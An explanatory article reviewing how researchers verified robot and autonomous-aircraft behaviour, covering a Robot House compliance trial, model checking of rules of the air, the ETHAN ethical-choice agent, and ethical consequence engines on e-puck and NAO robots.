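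The robot worked properly for some participants but was plainly faulty for the others, carrying out the wrong option when they selected something and sometimes driving in the wrong direction. It then asked every participant to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant and pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe. Finally, it gave them the password to the friend's account.

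According to the press release, 89.4% of participants followed the robot's instructions. This cannot be a share of the 40 participants, because 35 would be 87.5% and 36 would be 90%. It matches 143 of the 160 requests, at four per person. Twenty-seven people poured the juice, so the juice probably accounts for 13 of the 17 refusals. That would fit the study's finding that people's willingness depended on whether they could undo the act, since they could retrieve letters from a bin but not juice from a plant pot.

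People who met the faulty robot rated it as significantly less trustworthy, yet they complied about as often as the others. Salem had been "convinced that common sense would prevail". The result shows that many people who distrust a robot will still do what it says. It doesn't prove that faults have no effect on compliance, since a trial with 40 people and so few refusals could have detected only a large difference.

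To measure trust, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed people videos of a robot making various kinds of error and asked them to predict whether it would succeed at picking up and placing objects. This is a sensible way to measure how reliable a robot seems. In the Robot House, though, it would have shown that people lost confidence in the robot without showing that they kept obeying it.

A follow-up paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), describes how the participants explained their behaviour. Twenty-six of the 40 said they had just followed instructions, and six expressed regret. Eight said they would not normally act this way or had complied because it was an experiment. The true number may be higher, because nobody asked participants about this directly. Some saw the robot as an extension of the researchers, and a few brought up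 Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience to authority.

Compliance might therefore be lower in someone's own home. The Harvard SEAS article *automaton we trust* describes a study in which Serena Booth's robot asked people to let it into student residences. People on their own let it in 19% of the time, while groups did so 71% of the time. Opening a door for a robot differs from throwing away a friend's letters, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that 89.4% is a poor estimate of how often people obey robots in general. Dangerous requests would be harder still to test realistically, because volunteers may assume that a university study is safe.

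### What the trial means for the model

Model checking was used to check whether the robot obeys the person, while the trial tested whether the person obeys the robot. Because these are different requirements, the trial neither corroborates nor contradicts the proofs. Cucco, Fisher and colleagues treat the two separately in *Towards Robots for Social Engagement*, using the trial as evidence about trust and the model checking as evidence about whether a robot meets its requirements.

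The trial is still relevant to the proofs because the faulty robot sometimes carried out a different option from the one participants selected, which the Brahms model rules out. The kitchen formula applies when the robot *believes* the person has told it to go to the kitchen, so a robot that mistook "kitchen" for "sofa" and drove to the sofa would still satisfy the formula. Webster and colleagues exclude such mistakes by assuming that the sensors are always accurate. The trial suggests that if this assumption fails, users will notice the mistake and trust the robot less but may well keep following its instructions, so engineers shouldn't count on them as a safeguard.

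The modelled person is also too harmless. When the robot suggests watching television together, this person always accepts, so the model checker never explores what happens after a refusal, although the real tablet also has options to send the robot away or let it continue its current task. Constant agreement is fairly close to how Salem and colleagues saw people respond to a robot's requests. But the model contains no letters to throw away and no laptop to open, so agreeing can never do damage. The model therefore assumes a sensible user, and so does the version with 133 combinations of activities, because those combinations come from a record of somebody's ordinary days.

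A better model would include harmful requests and let the person either comply or refuse each time. The model checker would explore both possibilities, so nobody would need to know how often people comply. The requirement could then apply to the robot alone:

```
A [ G ( robot_makes_request  =>  request_is_permitted ) ]
```

The property requires that the robot never ask for anything outside a list of permitted requests, which would exclude private and damaging acts. Disclosures, such as giving someone a password, would need a separate, similar property. Requirements like these are easy to overlook. Salem and colleagues point out that ISO 13482, the 2014 safety standard for personal care robots, covers hazards such as noise and movement but not the risk that people rely on a robot too much or too little.

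This check would be almost trivial for the 31 original rules, because someone could print out every sentence the robot can say and read the list. It becomes more useful once residents and carers can add rules. *Use and usability of software verification methods to detect behaviour interference* (Koay, Webster and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of such a system with 20 people in the Robot House. Users type in whatever they want the robot to say, and nothing in the system's description would prevent someone from adding "Please pour your juice into the plant".

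The system compares the conditions and priorities of new rules with those of existing rules and warns the user if one could block another. For instance, participants had to teach the robot one rule that sends it to the kitchen when the kettle is on and another that sends it to the sofa. The warnings helped people understand the conflict, and the researchers found no significant effect of technical background. They chose this simple comparison over a model checker partly because counterexamples are hard to explain to users.

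The comparison takes less than a second, but it only finds pairs of rules in which one rule's conditions include all of the other's. "The doorbell is ringing" and "the person has sent me to the kitchen" have nothing in common, so the system would give no warning about the conflict that Dixon and colleagues found with NuSMV. It also cannot determine whether a sentence is harmful, so a person would have to label each new request. The right label may depend on whose letters they are and what the owner wants. The people affected would need a say in this, as they have had in writing rules for care robots.

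Salem and colleagues give an example that would be easier to formalise. A malfunctioning robot reminds someone with dementia about the same dose several times, and the person takes the medicine each time. Checking the medicine property in the Brahms model would not reveal this fault, because the property still holds if the robot believes at 5 pm that the medicine is due and then announces it repeatedly. A stricter requirement would allow only one reminder per dose unless the robot has evidence that the person has not taken it.

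The interruptible medicine rule might break this requirement. In the fridge rule, the robot speaks first and waits until the end to record that it has alerted the user. If the medicine rule has the same order and the doorbell rings between those two steps, the robot will answer the door with no record of the reminder, then come back and repeat it. Dixon and colleagues' model already includes the rules, the interruptions and the doorbell, and each of their checks took less than 13 seconds.

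## Unmanned aircraft: checking the rules of the air, and when to break them

The researchers who checked the home robot had to decide for themselves what it ought to do, but for aircraft the law already settles much of this. The UK's Rules of the Air cover such things as how aircraft avoid each other, how low they may fly and when they need permission from air traffic control. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues (2014) tested whether a program could follow rules from the 2010 edition in place of a pilot. Two of these researchers also helped to develop ETHAN, a program that can break a rule in an emergency.

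### A program in the pilot's seat

The program that Webster and colleagues checked, called the Executive, controls a virtual aircraft. It is a BDI agent, which means that it chooses actions by explicit rules over its beliefs, desires and intentions. These words are metaphors. A belief is a stored piece of data such as `altitude(1000)`, a desire is a goal such as completing the mission, and an intention is something the program has committed to doing in pursuit of a goal. A programmer writes the plans that connect them. One plan amounts to this:

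```
when  the sensor reports an intruder
if    flight phase is "cruise"
then  set flight phase to "emergency avoid"
```

The Executive makes only the high-level decisions. A route planner works out where to fly, and a flight control system operates the engine and control surfaces. The Executive polls seven subsystems in turn, including the route planner, the fuel sensor and the link to air traffic control. Polling prevents a flood of messages and reduces the number of states to check.

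For BERT 2, the researchers wrote a separate model of the robot by hand. Here the model checker, Agent JPF, ran the Executive's own code and explored every branch where the surroundings could produce a different input. Running the code directly avoids mistakes in translating it into a model, but it is slow. For most of the checks, the researchers modelled the surroundings as just the messages the subsystems might send, and assumed the sensors were always accurate. An earlier report by Webster, Fisher and colleagues, *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, added probabilities to a simpler model, which makes it possible to study imperfect sensors.

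### Three rules, one formula

Under the Rules of the Air, two aircraft that approach each other head-on and might collide must both turn right. Webster and colleagues wrote this as follows, with the names shortened:

```
G ( B intruder  =>  F B emergency_avoid )
```

B means "the Executive believes". Whenever the Executive believes that an intruder is on a collision course, it must eventually believe that the aircraft is in the "emergency avoid" phase.

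The formula does not mention turning right. The researchers consider it adequate because their route planner steers right once that phase begins, but the formula would still hold if a faulty planner steered left. The formula also sets no deadline, and it applies only to intruders that the sensor has reported.

They used the same formula for two other rules. One requires the commander to take all possible measures to avoid a collision, and the other forbids flying close enough to another aircraft to risk a collision. They reasoned that the Executive can only help avoid a collision by changing the flight phase. That is true of this program, but it means that most of what these three rules require depends on the sensor, the planner and the flight controls, which the researchers assumed to work.

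Of the 23 properties checked, eight came from the Rules of the Air and 15 from airmanship, meaning what people expect of a competent pilot beyond the written rules. The airmanship requirements were based on interviews with experts. "Pay attention to fuel levels" became a requirement that the Executive never stop polling the fuel subsystem. Another property requires the Executive to stop trying to complete its mission once the mission is complete, an instruction a human pilot wouldn't need. Some legal wording was harder to translate because it means neither "always" nor "eventually", such as the rule that an aircraft must leave the landing area "as soon as it is possible" after landing.

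### A fuel error and a missing 309 feet

Webster and colleagues had already flown the virtual aircraft in their simulator when the model checker found an error in the Executive. The Executive failed a property that requires it to eventually delete each fuel reading. If an old reading stays in memory beside a new one, the Executive might use the wrong one and approve a route that the aircraft doesn't have enough fuel to fly.

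The model checker found the violation in under six minutes and produced a trace. In it, the Executive still had a fuel reading of 200 litres in its memory at the end of the flight, when the aircraft was parked at Sumburgh airport. The researchers first examined the plans for landing, which were correct. The Executive received fuel readings at three points in the mission but deleted them at only two, and the missing deletion was before take-off. The researchers added it and ran the check again, and the property held after a run of almost two hours.

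The simulator had not revealed the error because the aircraft had enough fuel in every scenario. The BERT 2 tests missed faults in the same way because the people in them cooperated. A simulated flight that ran short of fuel might have exposed the error, but someone would have had to think of testing that case.

The simulator was more useful for a rule involving distance. The 500-foot rule forbids flying within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure, and the researchers applied it to other aircraft. A model made only of messages contains no distances, so they built a more detailed one with positions, headings and speeds. It covered one scenario, in which an intruder approaches head-on and never changes course. The unmanned aircraft turns right when its sensor detects the intruder, and turns back once the danger has passed. The model checker tried sensor ranges from 16,700 to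 20,000 feet in steps of one metre, and the aircraft were never less than 500 feet apart.

With a sensor range of 20,000 feet, the closest approach was 1,129 feet in the formal model but only 820 feet in the flight simulator. The model overstated the safety margin partly because its aircraft changed heading by 10.6° instantly, while the simulated aircraft turned at 0.83° per second and would have needed about 13 seconds. Adding this turn rate to the model reduced the closest approach to 929 feet. The remaining 109-foot difference might be due to the time an aircraft takes to roll into a turn, which the model still left out. Webster and colleagues then repeated the check, and the 500-foot rule held for the same sensor ranges.

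This partial agreement is better evidence than the matching success rates for BERT 2, which came from putting the trial's failure rates into the model. Here, the team entered a turn rate, and the model's separation, which was not an input, moved closer to the simulator's. But they compared the model and simulator only at the longest sensor range, which gives the aircraft the most time to turn. A simulation at 16,700 feet would have tested the result where the margin is probably smallest. The simulator's proximity sensor was also a placeholder that did not check whether an intruder was on a collision course.

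Adding detail to a formal model can make a check less thorough. If the model represents the sensor as either on or off, the model checker can try both values. In a model with positions and speeds, the intruder might never come close enough to trigger the sensor, so the checker would never explore the emergency. Webster and colleagues therefore suggest using several models with different levels of detail.

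During real flights, an onboard assertion monitor could check separation directly. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes the verification of a monitor that checks whether an unmanned aircraft stays "well clear" of others. The monitor uses relative positions and velocities to calculate whether two aircraft are converging horizontally and vertically.

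### When turning right fails

Sometimes the safest thing a pilot can do is break a rule. Webster and colleagues count this as part of airmanship, but none of their 23 properties covers it. In a 2015 talk, *How Do I Know My Robot Is Safe?*, Dennis asked what the aircraft does when obeying the rules would cause a crash.

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) presents ETHAN as a way for a BDI agent to choose between plans ethically, in a form that a model checker can verify. An earlier paper, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013), explains how ETHAN works and includes the example below.

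The agent normally uses plans that follow the Rules of the Air. If no such plan applies, or if it has tried one without success, it requests new plans from an external planner. The planner labels each plan with the principles it might violate. Every principle has a rank for the current phase of flight, and a higher rank means a more serious violation. The agent picks the plan whose worst violation is least serious. If two plans tie, it picks the one with fewer violations at that rank, and if they still tie, it compares them at the next rank down.

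Suppose an aircraft approaches head-on. The agent turns right, as the rule requires, but the intruder keeps coming. The agent has no other plan that obeys the rules, so the planner supplies three:

| Plan | Principles it might violate, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | turn-right rule (2) |
| Make an emergency landing | 500-foot rule (2), hit nothing on the ground (3), hit no aircraft (4) |
| Return to base | hit no aircraft (4) |

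The agent turns left because the worst violation in that plan has rank 2, while landing and returning to base each risk hitting an aircraft, a violation of rank 4. The intruder matches this turn too. Of the two remaining plans, only landing also has a violation of rank 3, so the agent returns to base, which succeeds.

### What the model checker proved

Dennis and colleagues model-checked this scenario with an intruder that could appear or disappear at any moment, so that each plan might succeed or fail. They used one formula for each of the four principles. The one about objects on the ground amounts to this:

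```
G ( B chosen_plan_violates(ground)
      =>  B others_violate(ground or aircraft) )
```

If the chosen plan might hit something on the ground, every other untried plan must risk hitting something on the ground or another aircraft. All four formulas held. Each check explored 54 states and took less than half a minute.

Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, say the result shows that the agent violates a principle only because all the other options are worse. The four formulas in the 2013 paper show slightly less, because they also hold when an alternative is equally bad at its worst. In the example, an agent that chose the emergency landing after the failed left turn would satisfy all four formulas, although the ranking favours returning to base. Dennis and colleagues note that further properties of the same kind could establish that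 the agent always picks the most ethical plan.

### The ranking, the labels and normal flight

Even a complete proof of this kind would show only that the agent follows its ranking, which could itself be badly wrong. In another scenario in the 2013 paper, an aircraft's brakes fail on the runway, and it can veer left into the runway lights, veer right towards a member of staff or continue towards a crewed aircraft. The text ranks damage to the unmanned aircraft itself as the least serious outcome and a collision with the crewed aircraft as the most serious, so the agent veers left. The program listing has the four ranks in reverse order, presumably by mistake. With those ranks, an agent using the paper's method of comparison would continue straight towards the crewed aircraft, and a model checker would confirm that it had followed its ranking.

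The ranking also does not account for how likely or how extensive a violation is. A remote chance of hitting an aircraft counts the same as a near-certain collision. Since no number of minor violations can outweigh a more serious one, an agent that ranks harm to animals above damage to property would destroy any amount of property to avoid a small risk to one animal.

The agent's choice depends just as much on the labels. Dennis and colleagues wrote the plans and labels for each scenario by hand because they did not build a general planner. Turning left has only one label, for breaking the turn-right rule. But if the other pilot belatedly obeys that rule, both aircraft will move to the same side, so turning left arguably risks a collision too. If it also had a label for that risk, the agent would return to base at once. If the emergency landing instead lost its label for hitting an aircraft,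 the agent would choose to land after the left turn failed. The proof gives no reason to prefer one set of labels over another.

ETHAN also relies on the assumption that normal operation is already ethical, which Dennis and Fisher say testing or verification should have established beforehand. The agent therefore uses its ranking only when its ordinary plans run out or fail. If a second aircraft were flying on the right, the agent would still begin by turning right, unless the route planner prevented it. This design addresses only part of Dennis's question about rules that cause a crash, because the agent has to try obeying the rule before it can break it.

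Trying plans one after another also takes time. Turning from 10.6° right of the original course to 10.6° left would take about 26 seconds at the turn rate in Webster and colleagues' simulator. The proof covers the order of the agent's choices but not whether the aircraft has time to carry them out. Simulated flights could test this, but the 2013 paper reports none.

### Evidence from pilots and regulators

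Neither project included a trial with people or flew a real aircraft, although other researchers have combined a proof about a decision module with tests on a physical robot. Pilots and other experts contributed only at the start. Webster and colleagues interviewed experts about airmanship, and Dennis and colleagues developed their scenarios with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot.

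Under the 2010 UK guidance that Webster and colleagues cite, unmanned aircraft should be as safe as crewed ones, behave equivalently and be transparent to other airspace users. A model checker can't determine whether other pilots and air traffic controllers find an aircraft's behaviour understandable.

Researchers could put pilots in a flight simulator, give them ETHAN's emergencies and compare their choices with the agent's. Other pilots could fly the intruder, to show how people react when an aircraft unexpectedly turns left. A separate group could label the plans without seeing the existing labels. If the pilots disagreed widely, researchers would have reason to doubt the ranking or the labels. Even if they agreed, that would not establish what the aircraft ought to do, and Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue that asking stakeholders for their values is not enough to guarantee that such a system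 is correct.

Other evidence would have to come from regulators. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) suggests starting from the way authorities license human pilots. Pilots take a written exam on the rules, but a program could memorise the answers without being able to use them, so the paper proposes that it should have to apply the rules in a range of scenarios. Engineers would also have to list abilities that examiners take for granted in people, such as noticing that a wing has come off.

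Fisher and colleagues want regulators to specify which rules matter most, when an aircraft may break them and which outcomes are worse than others. In one of their examples, an aircraft about to crash should cross a forbidden boundary to come down in an unpopulated area rather than among people, and its operator should tell air traffic control. A rule may also allow no exceptions. They report that German law at the time did not let drivers break the speed limit even to save a life. They distinguish following rules in normal situations from applying principles in unexpected ones. In 2020, they knew of no proposals for testing the part of a system that applies principles.

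Costello and Xu (2020), in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, likewise found no clear path for certifying an aircraft to make decisions reserved for qualified pilots. They proposed a preliminary approach for one such decision, choosing a landing site. In the United States, the main regulation for small commercial drones, Part 107, requires a certified remote pilot and, according to *Computing on the Fly* (2026), addresses piloted operations rather than autonomous fleets. Regulators would also need evidence about the checking tools. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that Agent JPF would have to pass a rigorous qualification process before an aviation authority could accept its results.

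## The robot that keeps others from a hole: proof and experiment disagree

ETHAN, the aircraft program, depends on hand-written labels for what each plan might violate. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) instead describes a small robot that uses a simulator to predict the consequences of its actions. This robot may leave its task and risk a collision to keep another robot, standing in for a human, out of a hole. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rewrote the decision program so that a model checker could verify it, in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*. When two "humans" headed for the hole, at least one always stayed out in the formal model, but this happened in only 58% of runs with the real robot.

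### A simulator inside the robot

The robot is an e-puck, a simple wheeled research robot. Every half second, a program called the consequence engine simulates about 30 possible moves, each over the next ten seconds, to predict what would happen to the robot and anyone nearby. The simulator needs more computing power than the e-puck has, so it runs on a laptop connected by WiFi.

Winfield and colleagues explain the idea with a robot and a person who are both approaching a hole. They score each predicted outcome for danger, with 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall:

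| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

The rule for choosing is roughly this:

```
if    the person is equally safe whatever the robot does
then  choose an action that is safe for the robot
else  choose the action that is least unsafe for the person
```

Only "ahead right" reduces the danger to the person, so the robot takes it and accepts the collision.

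In the experiments, the hole was a 60 cm square that existed only in the first robot's software, and a second e-puck played the human. The second robot had no information about the hole and drove straight towards it, but it steered away from obstacles, so the first robot could divert it by getting in its way. The first robot succeeded in every run. Its engine wrongly predicted that the second robot would travel in a perfectly straight line, but it updated this prediction every half second, so the error shrank as the two robots got closer.

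### Two stand-ins at once

The team then added a second stand-in, at the same distance from the hole as the first. In 33 runs, the robot saved one stand-in 16 times, both three times and neither 14 times (Winfield, *Experiments designing an ethical robot*, Robohub, 2014). It therefore saved at least one in 58% of runs and both in 9%.

In the 14 failures, the robot had enough time to save one of the stand-ins. The videos showed it setting off towards one, turning towards the other, and reaching neither in time. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, attributes this "dithering" to the engine's ability to change its decision every half second. Deciding afresh each time made the robot reliable with one stand-in but unreliable with two, because the engine kept no record of which one it had already chosen.

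Many of the successes were partly due to luck. The robots never started in exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one stand-in slightly earlier, which gave the robot a head start. Winfield and colleagues could have programmed a rule for choosing between the two, but they left it out because they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis rather than an engineering one. That is a fair reason not to rank one person above another, but a rule that made the robot finish one rescue before starting the next would not need such a ranking and might have prevented much of the dithering.

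### The same scenario on a grid

Dennis and colleagues wanted the ethical part of the program to be a separate component that they could verify. Their model checker, Agent JPF, works on Java programs, so they wrote a new consequence engine and a simple simulated world in Java. They built the prototype in less than a week.

The new engine uses the same scores of 0, 4 and 10. For each action, it first adds up the predicted danger to all the humans, and it keeps only the actions with the lowest total. If several remain, it keeps those with the least predicted danger to the robot. The robot then takes the remaining action that brings it closest to its goal.

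The world is a 5 by 5 grid with the hole in the centre. The robot and two humans start along one side, and the hole lies between the robot and its goal. In each turn, the robot can move in a straight line to any square, while each human has a 50% chance of taking a step towards the hole. A human on a square next to the hole is in danger, and the robot can stop them falling in by colliding with them.

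Agent JPF proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fall, because they sometimes do fall. The researchers therefore added two signals to the model, one for when a human is in danger and one for when the robot has a safe path to that human. They proved that if the robot believes that human 1 is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, human 1 does not fall. The same property held for human 2.

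The researchers had not necessarily expected both properties to hold, since the robot might have to choose between two people in danger. But whenever both humans stepped towards the hole together, the hole lay between the robot and human 2. The robot had no safe path to human 2, so the property did not require a rescue.

### A probability the wrong way round

The team also exported the model to PRISM to calculate how often each human falls. According to the paper, human 1 never falls, and human 2 falls with a probability of 0.71875. The second figure appears to be the wrong way round. Verifiable Autonomy's *Developing an Ethical Consequence Engine* (2014), the project's published work log, includes the query that produced it:

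```
P=? [ G (not human2_in_hole) ]
```

This asks how likely it is that human 2 *never* falls. The probability of a fall is therefore 0.28125, or 9/32. The rules of the grid give the same answer by hand, because human 2 can fall in three ways:

- Only human 2 steps forward in the first turn (probability 1/4). The robot is now across the hole and cannot help, and human 2 takes the fatal second step half the time. This contributes 1/8.
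- Both humans step forward in the first turn (1/4). The robot goes to human 1, and human 2 falls half the time. This contributes another 1/8.
- Only human 1 steps forward (1/4), and human 2 stays put while the robot goes to help (1/2). The robot then heads for its goal again, and human 2 takes two steps in a row while the hole is in the way (1/4). This contributes 1/32.

The correction makes the disagreement with the experiment larger:

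| Result | 33 runs with e-pucks | Grid model |
|---|---|---|
| Both fall | 42% | 0% |
| One falls | 48% | 28% |
| Neither falls | 9% | 72% |

Chance cannot explain this difference. With 33 runs, the robot's true rate of saving at least one stand-in could easily be about 16 percentage points above or below 58%, but even 74% is far from 100%.

### Where the difference comes from

Dennis and colleagues mainly blame the crude grid, on which the robot can reach any square in one turn. The real robot could travel at most 1 metre in ten seconds, while the stand-ins travelled 0.7 metres. A safe path guarantees a rescue on the grid, but on the laboratory floor the robot also has to arrive in time. The model also could not reveal the dithering, because the simulated robot completes each move before it makes another decision and so cannot change course halfway.

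The humans also behave differently. The stand-ins drove steadily towards the hole and came into danger at about the same time in every run. On the grid, where each step depends on a coin toss, both humans step forward in the first turn in only a quarter of runs. In another quarter, neither does, and the robot reaches its goal before anyone can fall. The 72% in the table therefore includes many runs in which nobody needed saving.

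The way the robot chooses among equally ethical moves also affects the result. On the grid, its first move always takes it to the same far corner, the closest it can safely get to its goal, so human 2 is the one it cannot reach when both are in danger. Dennis and colleagues note that the result would have been different if the robot had chosen at random between equally close squares. Human 1 would then sometimes have been out of reach, but the robot would still not have faced two people it could save. The model therefore never included the dilemma the experiment was designed to create.

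The real robot also scored each move with a weighted sum rather than following a strict order of priorities. One term favoured moves towards its goal, and a stronger one favoured moves towards a robot in danger. When two robots were in danger, it tried to save both at once. Dennis and colleagues point out that suitable weights can reproduce the strict order, and say that Winfield's team chose such weights. But even if the two methods rank every outcome identically, a strict order does not determine how to divide time between two people in equal danger.

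Finally, the verified program differed from the one on the robot. Agent JPF checks a program's real code, as it did for the unmanned aircraft, but here it checked a Java rewrite of a Python original. Dennis and Fisher say the rewrite converted numerical scores into logical reasoning about how bad an outcome is and who suffers it. In their lecture slides *Verifiable Autonomy*, Fisher and Dennis say that confidence increases when researchers verify the same program that they use in simulation. The e-puck results did not have this advantage, so a mistake in the Python program could have gone unnoticed even with a perfect model of the arena.

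### What another round would need

Webster and colleagues kept revising their models of BERT 2 until the success rates matched. Dennis and colleagues explained the mismatch but did not revise the grid. A revised model would need robots that move at realistic speeds, stand-ins that drive steadily towards the hole with small random differences in timing and direction, and a new decision every half second.

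A finer grid would take a lot of computation. The real arena measured 220 by 180 cm, or 396 squares with 10 cm sides. Three robots could occupy those squares in about 62 million combinations, before counting the direction each one faces. A smaller model that tracks only the robot's distance from each stand-in and the time each stand-in has left might be enough to reproduce the dithering.

As with BERT 2, the best test of a revised model would be a new prediction, such as how many stand-ins the robot saves if one of them starts two seconds early, or if the engine has to finish one rescue before starting another. The team could then check the prediction with the e-pucks. Hardware tests would still be necessary. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a robot arm for catching space debris that seemed to meet some requirements in simulation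 until tests exposed the limits of the physical hardware.

The verified engine should also control the robot in these tests. Dennis and colleagues planned to do this through the Robot Operating System, and some of them later linked a verified ethical layer to a NAO humanoid robot.

### Proving the choice alone

Dennis and colleagues also verified the consequence engine without the grid, using a method from *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013). Engineers prove that the program never deliberately chooses something it believes to be bad, rather than proving that nothing bad ever happens. They give the program every possible combination of inputs, so they don't need to model how the world produces them.

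The engine had to choose among four unnamed actions, a1 to a4. Each could have any combination of four predicted outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision and the robot in a collision. That makes 16 possible predictions per action and 65,536 combinations for all four. Agent JPF explored them all, and the work log reports that one property took almost two hours to check. That property amounts to this:

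```
G ( B selected(a1) and B outcome(a1, human_in_hole)
      =>  B outcome(a2, human_in_hole)
          and B outcome(a3, human_in_hole)
          and B outcome(a4, human_in_hole) )
```

The engine selects an action that it predicts will leave a human in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. A second property is that it selects an action that puts the robot in the hole only if each alternative also does so or puts a human in the hole or in a collision.

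The experiment does not contradict this proof, which assumes nothing about the robot's speed, the size of the arena or how people move. For the same reason, the proof cannot show that anyone will be saved. If the verified engine had controlled the e-puck, it could have chosen a move towards one stand-in and, half a second later, a move towards the other, each the best available according to its predictions at that moment. Every decision would be consistent with the proof, and both stand-ins could still fall. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their engine considers only one action at a time and cannot predict whether that action will leave it with only bad options later.

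The predictions could also be wrong. To show that a correct choice leads to a successful rescue, engineers would need to show that the simulator predicts falls accurately, that the robot carries out its chosen move in time, and that the person turns away when it gets close. The stand-ins always turned away because they were programmed to avoid obstacles. A real person might step around the robot and carry on towards the hole.

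Checking specific situations therefore remains useful, even with a model as crude as the grid. Dennis (2023), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, calls this "scenario probing" and uses the hole as an example. For example, the work log records that an early version of the engine scored each action by its worst outcome for any human, not the total for all of them. If both humans were in danger and the robot could reach only one, saving that person scored 10, the same as saving nobody, so the robot carried on to its goal. PRISM calculated a 12.5% chance that human 1 would fall and a 6.25% chance that both would. The next day, Dennis changed the engine to add up the scores, so saving one person scored 14 and saving nobody scored 20. Both probabilities then dropped to zero.

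The proof of the engine alone could not have exposed this mistake. The engine predicts only whether a human falls, not how many do, so the faulty version would also have satisfied both properties.

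## A NAO robot with Asimov's laws: proving the decision, testing the behaviour

In the e-puck study, the robot ran a Python program while the model checker verified a separate Java version. Some of the same researchers narrowed this gap in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), where a humanoid robot makes ethical choices using explicit rules, which a tool translates automatically for the model checker. They proved that the rules pick the best available option under a fixed ranking, and they showed the robot keeping another robot away from danger.

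Both robots were NAOs, small humanoids that walk on two legs. Winfield (2015), in *Towards ethical robots*, explains that the team switched because e-pucks were not ideal for what is really research on how people and robots interact. No people took part in the new experiments either. One NAO ran the ethical program and the other stood in for a person.

### Four modules between a task and a movement

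Robot control software often has three layers. The top layer sets goals, the middle one turns them into tasks such as "walk to B", and the bottom one turns tasks into movements. Bremner and colleagues added an ethical layer between tasks and movements, with four modules:

- The simulator predicts what each task would lead to for the robot and the person.
- The planner proposes extra tasks if all the existing ones would leave the person too close to danger.
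- The decision module, a BDI agent, compares the options and picks one.
- The recorder, or "ethical black box", logs the positions, predictions and beliefs, and the reasoning behind each choice.

The planner is needed because a layer that could only veto tasks might stop the robot from hurting someone but could never start a rescue. The planner proposes three points on the person's path: the earliest the robot can reach in time, and two further along.

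The simulator is crude. It assumes that the person walks in a straight line towards an object, does not know which objects are dangerous, and stops when within 0.5 metres of the robot. It guesses the destination by extending the person's direction of travel and picking the object closest to that line. The ethical layer repeats the whole process about once a second.

The decision module follows the three laws from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. A robot may not injure a person or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey people, unless that conflicts with the first law. It must protect itself, unless that conflicts with the first two. Bremner and colleagues chose these laws as a familiar test case and do not recommend them as a code of ethics. They note, for example, that the laws don't determine whom to save when two people are in danger and the robot can save only one.

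In simplified form, the module compares two options like this:

```
if    they differ in danger to the human   choose the safer for the human
else if  they differ in obedience          choose the more obedient
else if  they differ in danger to robot    choose the safer for the robot
else                                       use a tie-breaker
```

It measures danger by the distance to a dangerous object, and obedience by the distance to where someone has told the robot to go. If nobody has given an order, it skips the obedience comparison. The tie-breaker favours a longer wait at the interception point if the person is far from danger, and a shorter walk if the person is close, since a walking NAO may fall over.

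An earlier version of the robot combined everything into a single score. Bremner and colleagues replaced that score with ranked comparisons, which people can follow more easily. The change also helped with model checking, because arbitrary numerical values can make the number of states enormous or infinite.

### How thresholds change the choice

The comparisons use thresholds so that small changes in sensor readings do not affect the robot's behaviour too much. In most demonstrations, two options counted as equally safe for the stand-in if both kept it at least 1.5 metres from danger. Otherwise, the option that kept it farther from danger counted as safer. The same threshold applied to the robot's own safety.

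Suppose the stand-in is walking towards a dangerous object, A. The robot can walk to A, walk to a safe object, B, or intercept the stand-in at one of three points. The distances below are invented, but they lead to the same choices that the real robot made:

| Robot's option | Stand-in's closest distance to A | Robot's closest distance to A |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to A | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| Walk to B | 0.5 m | 1.8 m |
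| Intercept early | 1.9 m | 1.4 m |
| Intercept midway | 1.6 m | 1.1 m |
| Intercept late | 1.3 m | 0.8 m |

Only the early and midway points keep the stand-in at least 1.5 metres from A, so they tie on human safety. Nobody has given the robot an order, so the module next compares the danger to the robot. Both points are within 1.5 metres of A, but the early one is further away, so the robot goes there.

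If both thresholds were 1 metre, the early and midway points would count as safe for both robots. The tie-breaker would then choose the midway point, where the robot has longer to wait. The stand-in would stop 1.6 metres from A instead of 1.9, although the three laws and their order would stay the same.

For their last demonstration, Bremner and colleagues redefined danger as being within 0.5 metres of A instead of 1 metre, because the arena was too small for the tie-breaker to work properly with the original thresholds. They kept a margin of 0.5 metres for prediction errors. Changing the definition to suit the arena is reasonable in a demonstration, but the definition of danger should not depend on the size of the room in a robot that protects people.

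A threshold of 0.4 metres would defeat the purpose of the first law. Because the stand-in stops 0.5 metres from any object, it would count as safe whatever the robot did. The planner would propose no interceptions, and the robot would walk to B while the stand-in walked up to A.

### Five demonstrations

The arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres, and four cameras tracked both robots. The experimental script determined whether the robot's goal counted as its own or as an order from the stand-in.

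| Demonstration | Stand-in | Robot's goal | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | stays still | A (its own) | went to B |
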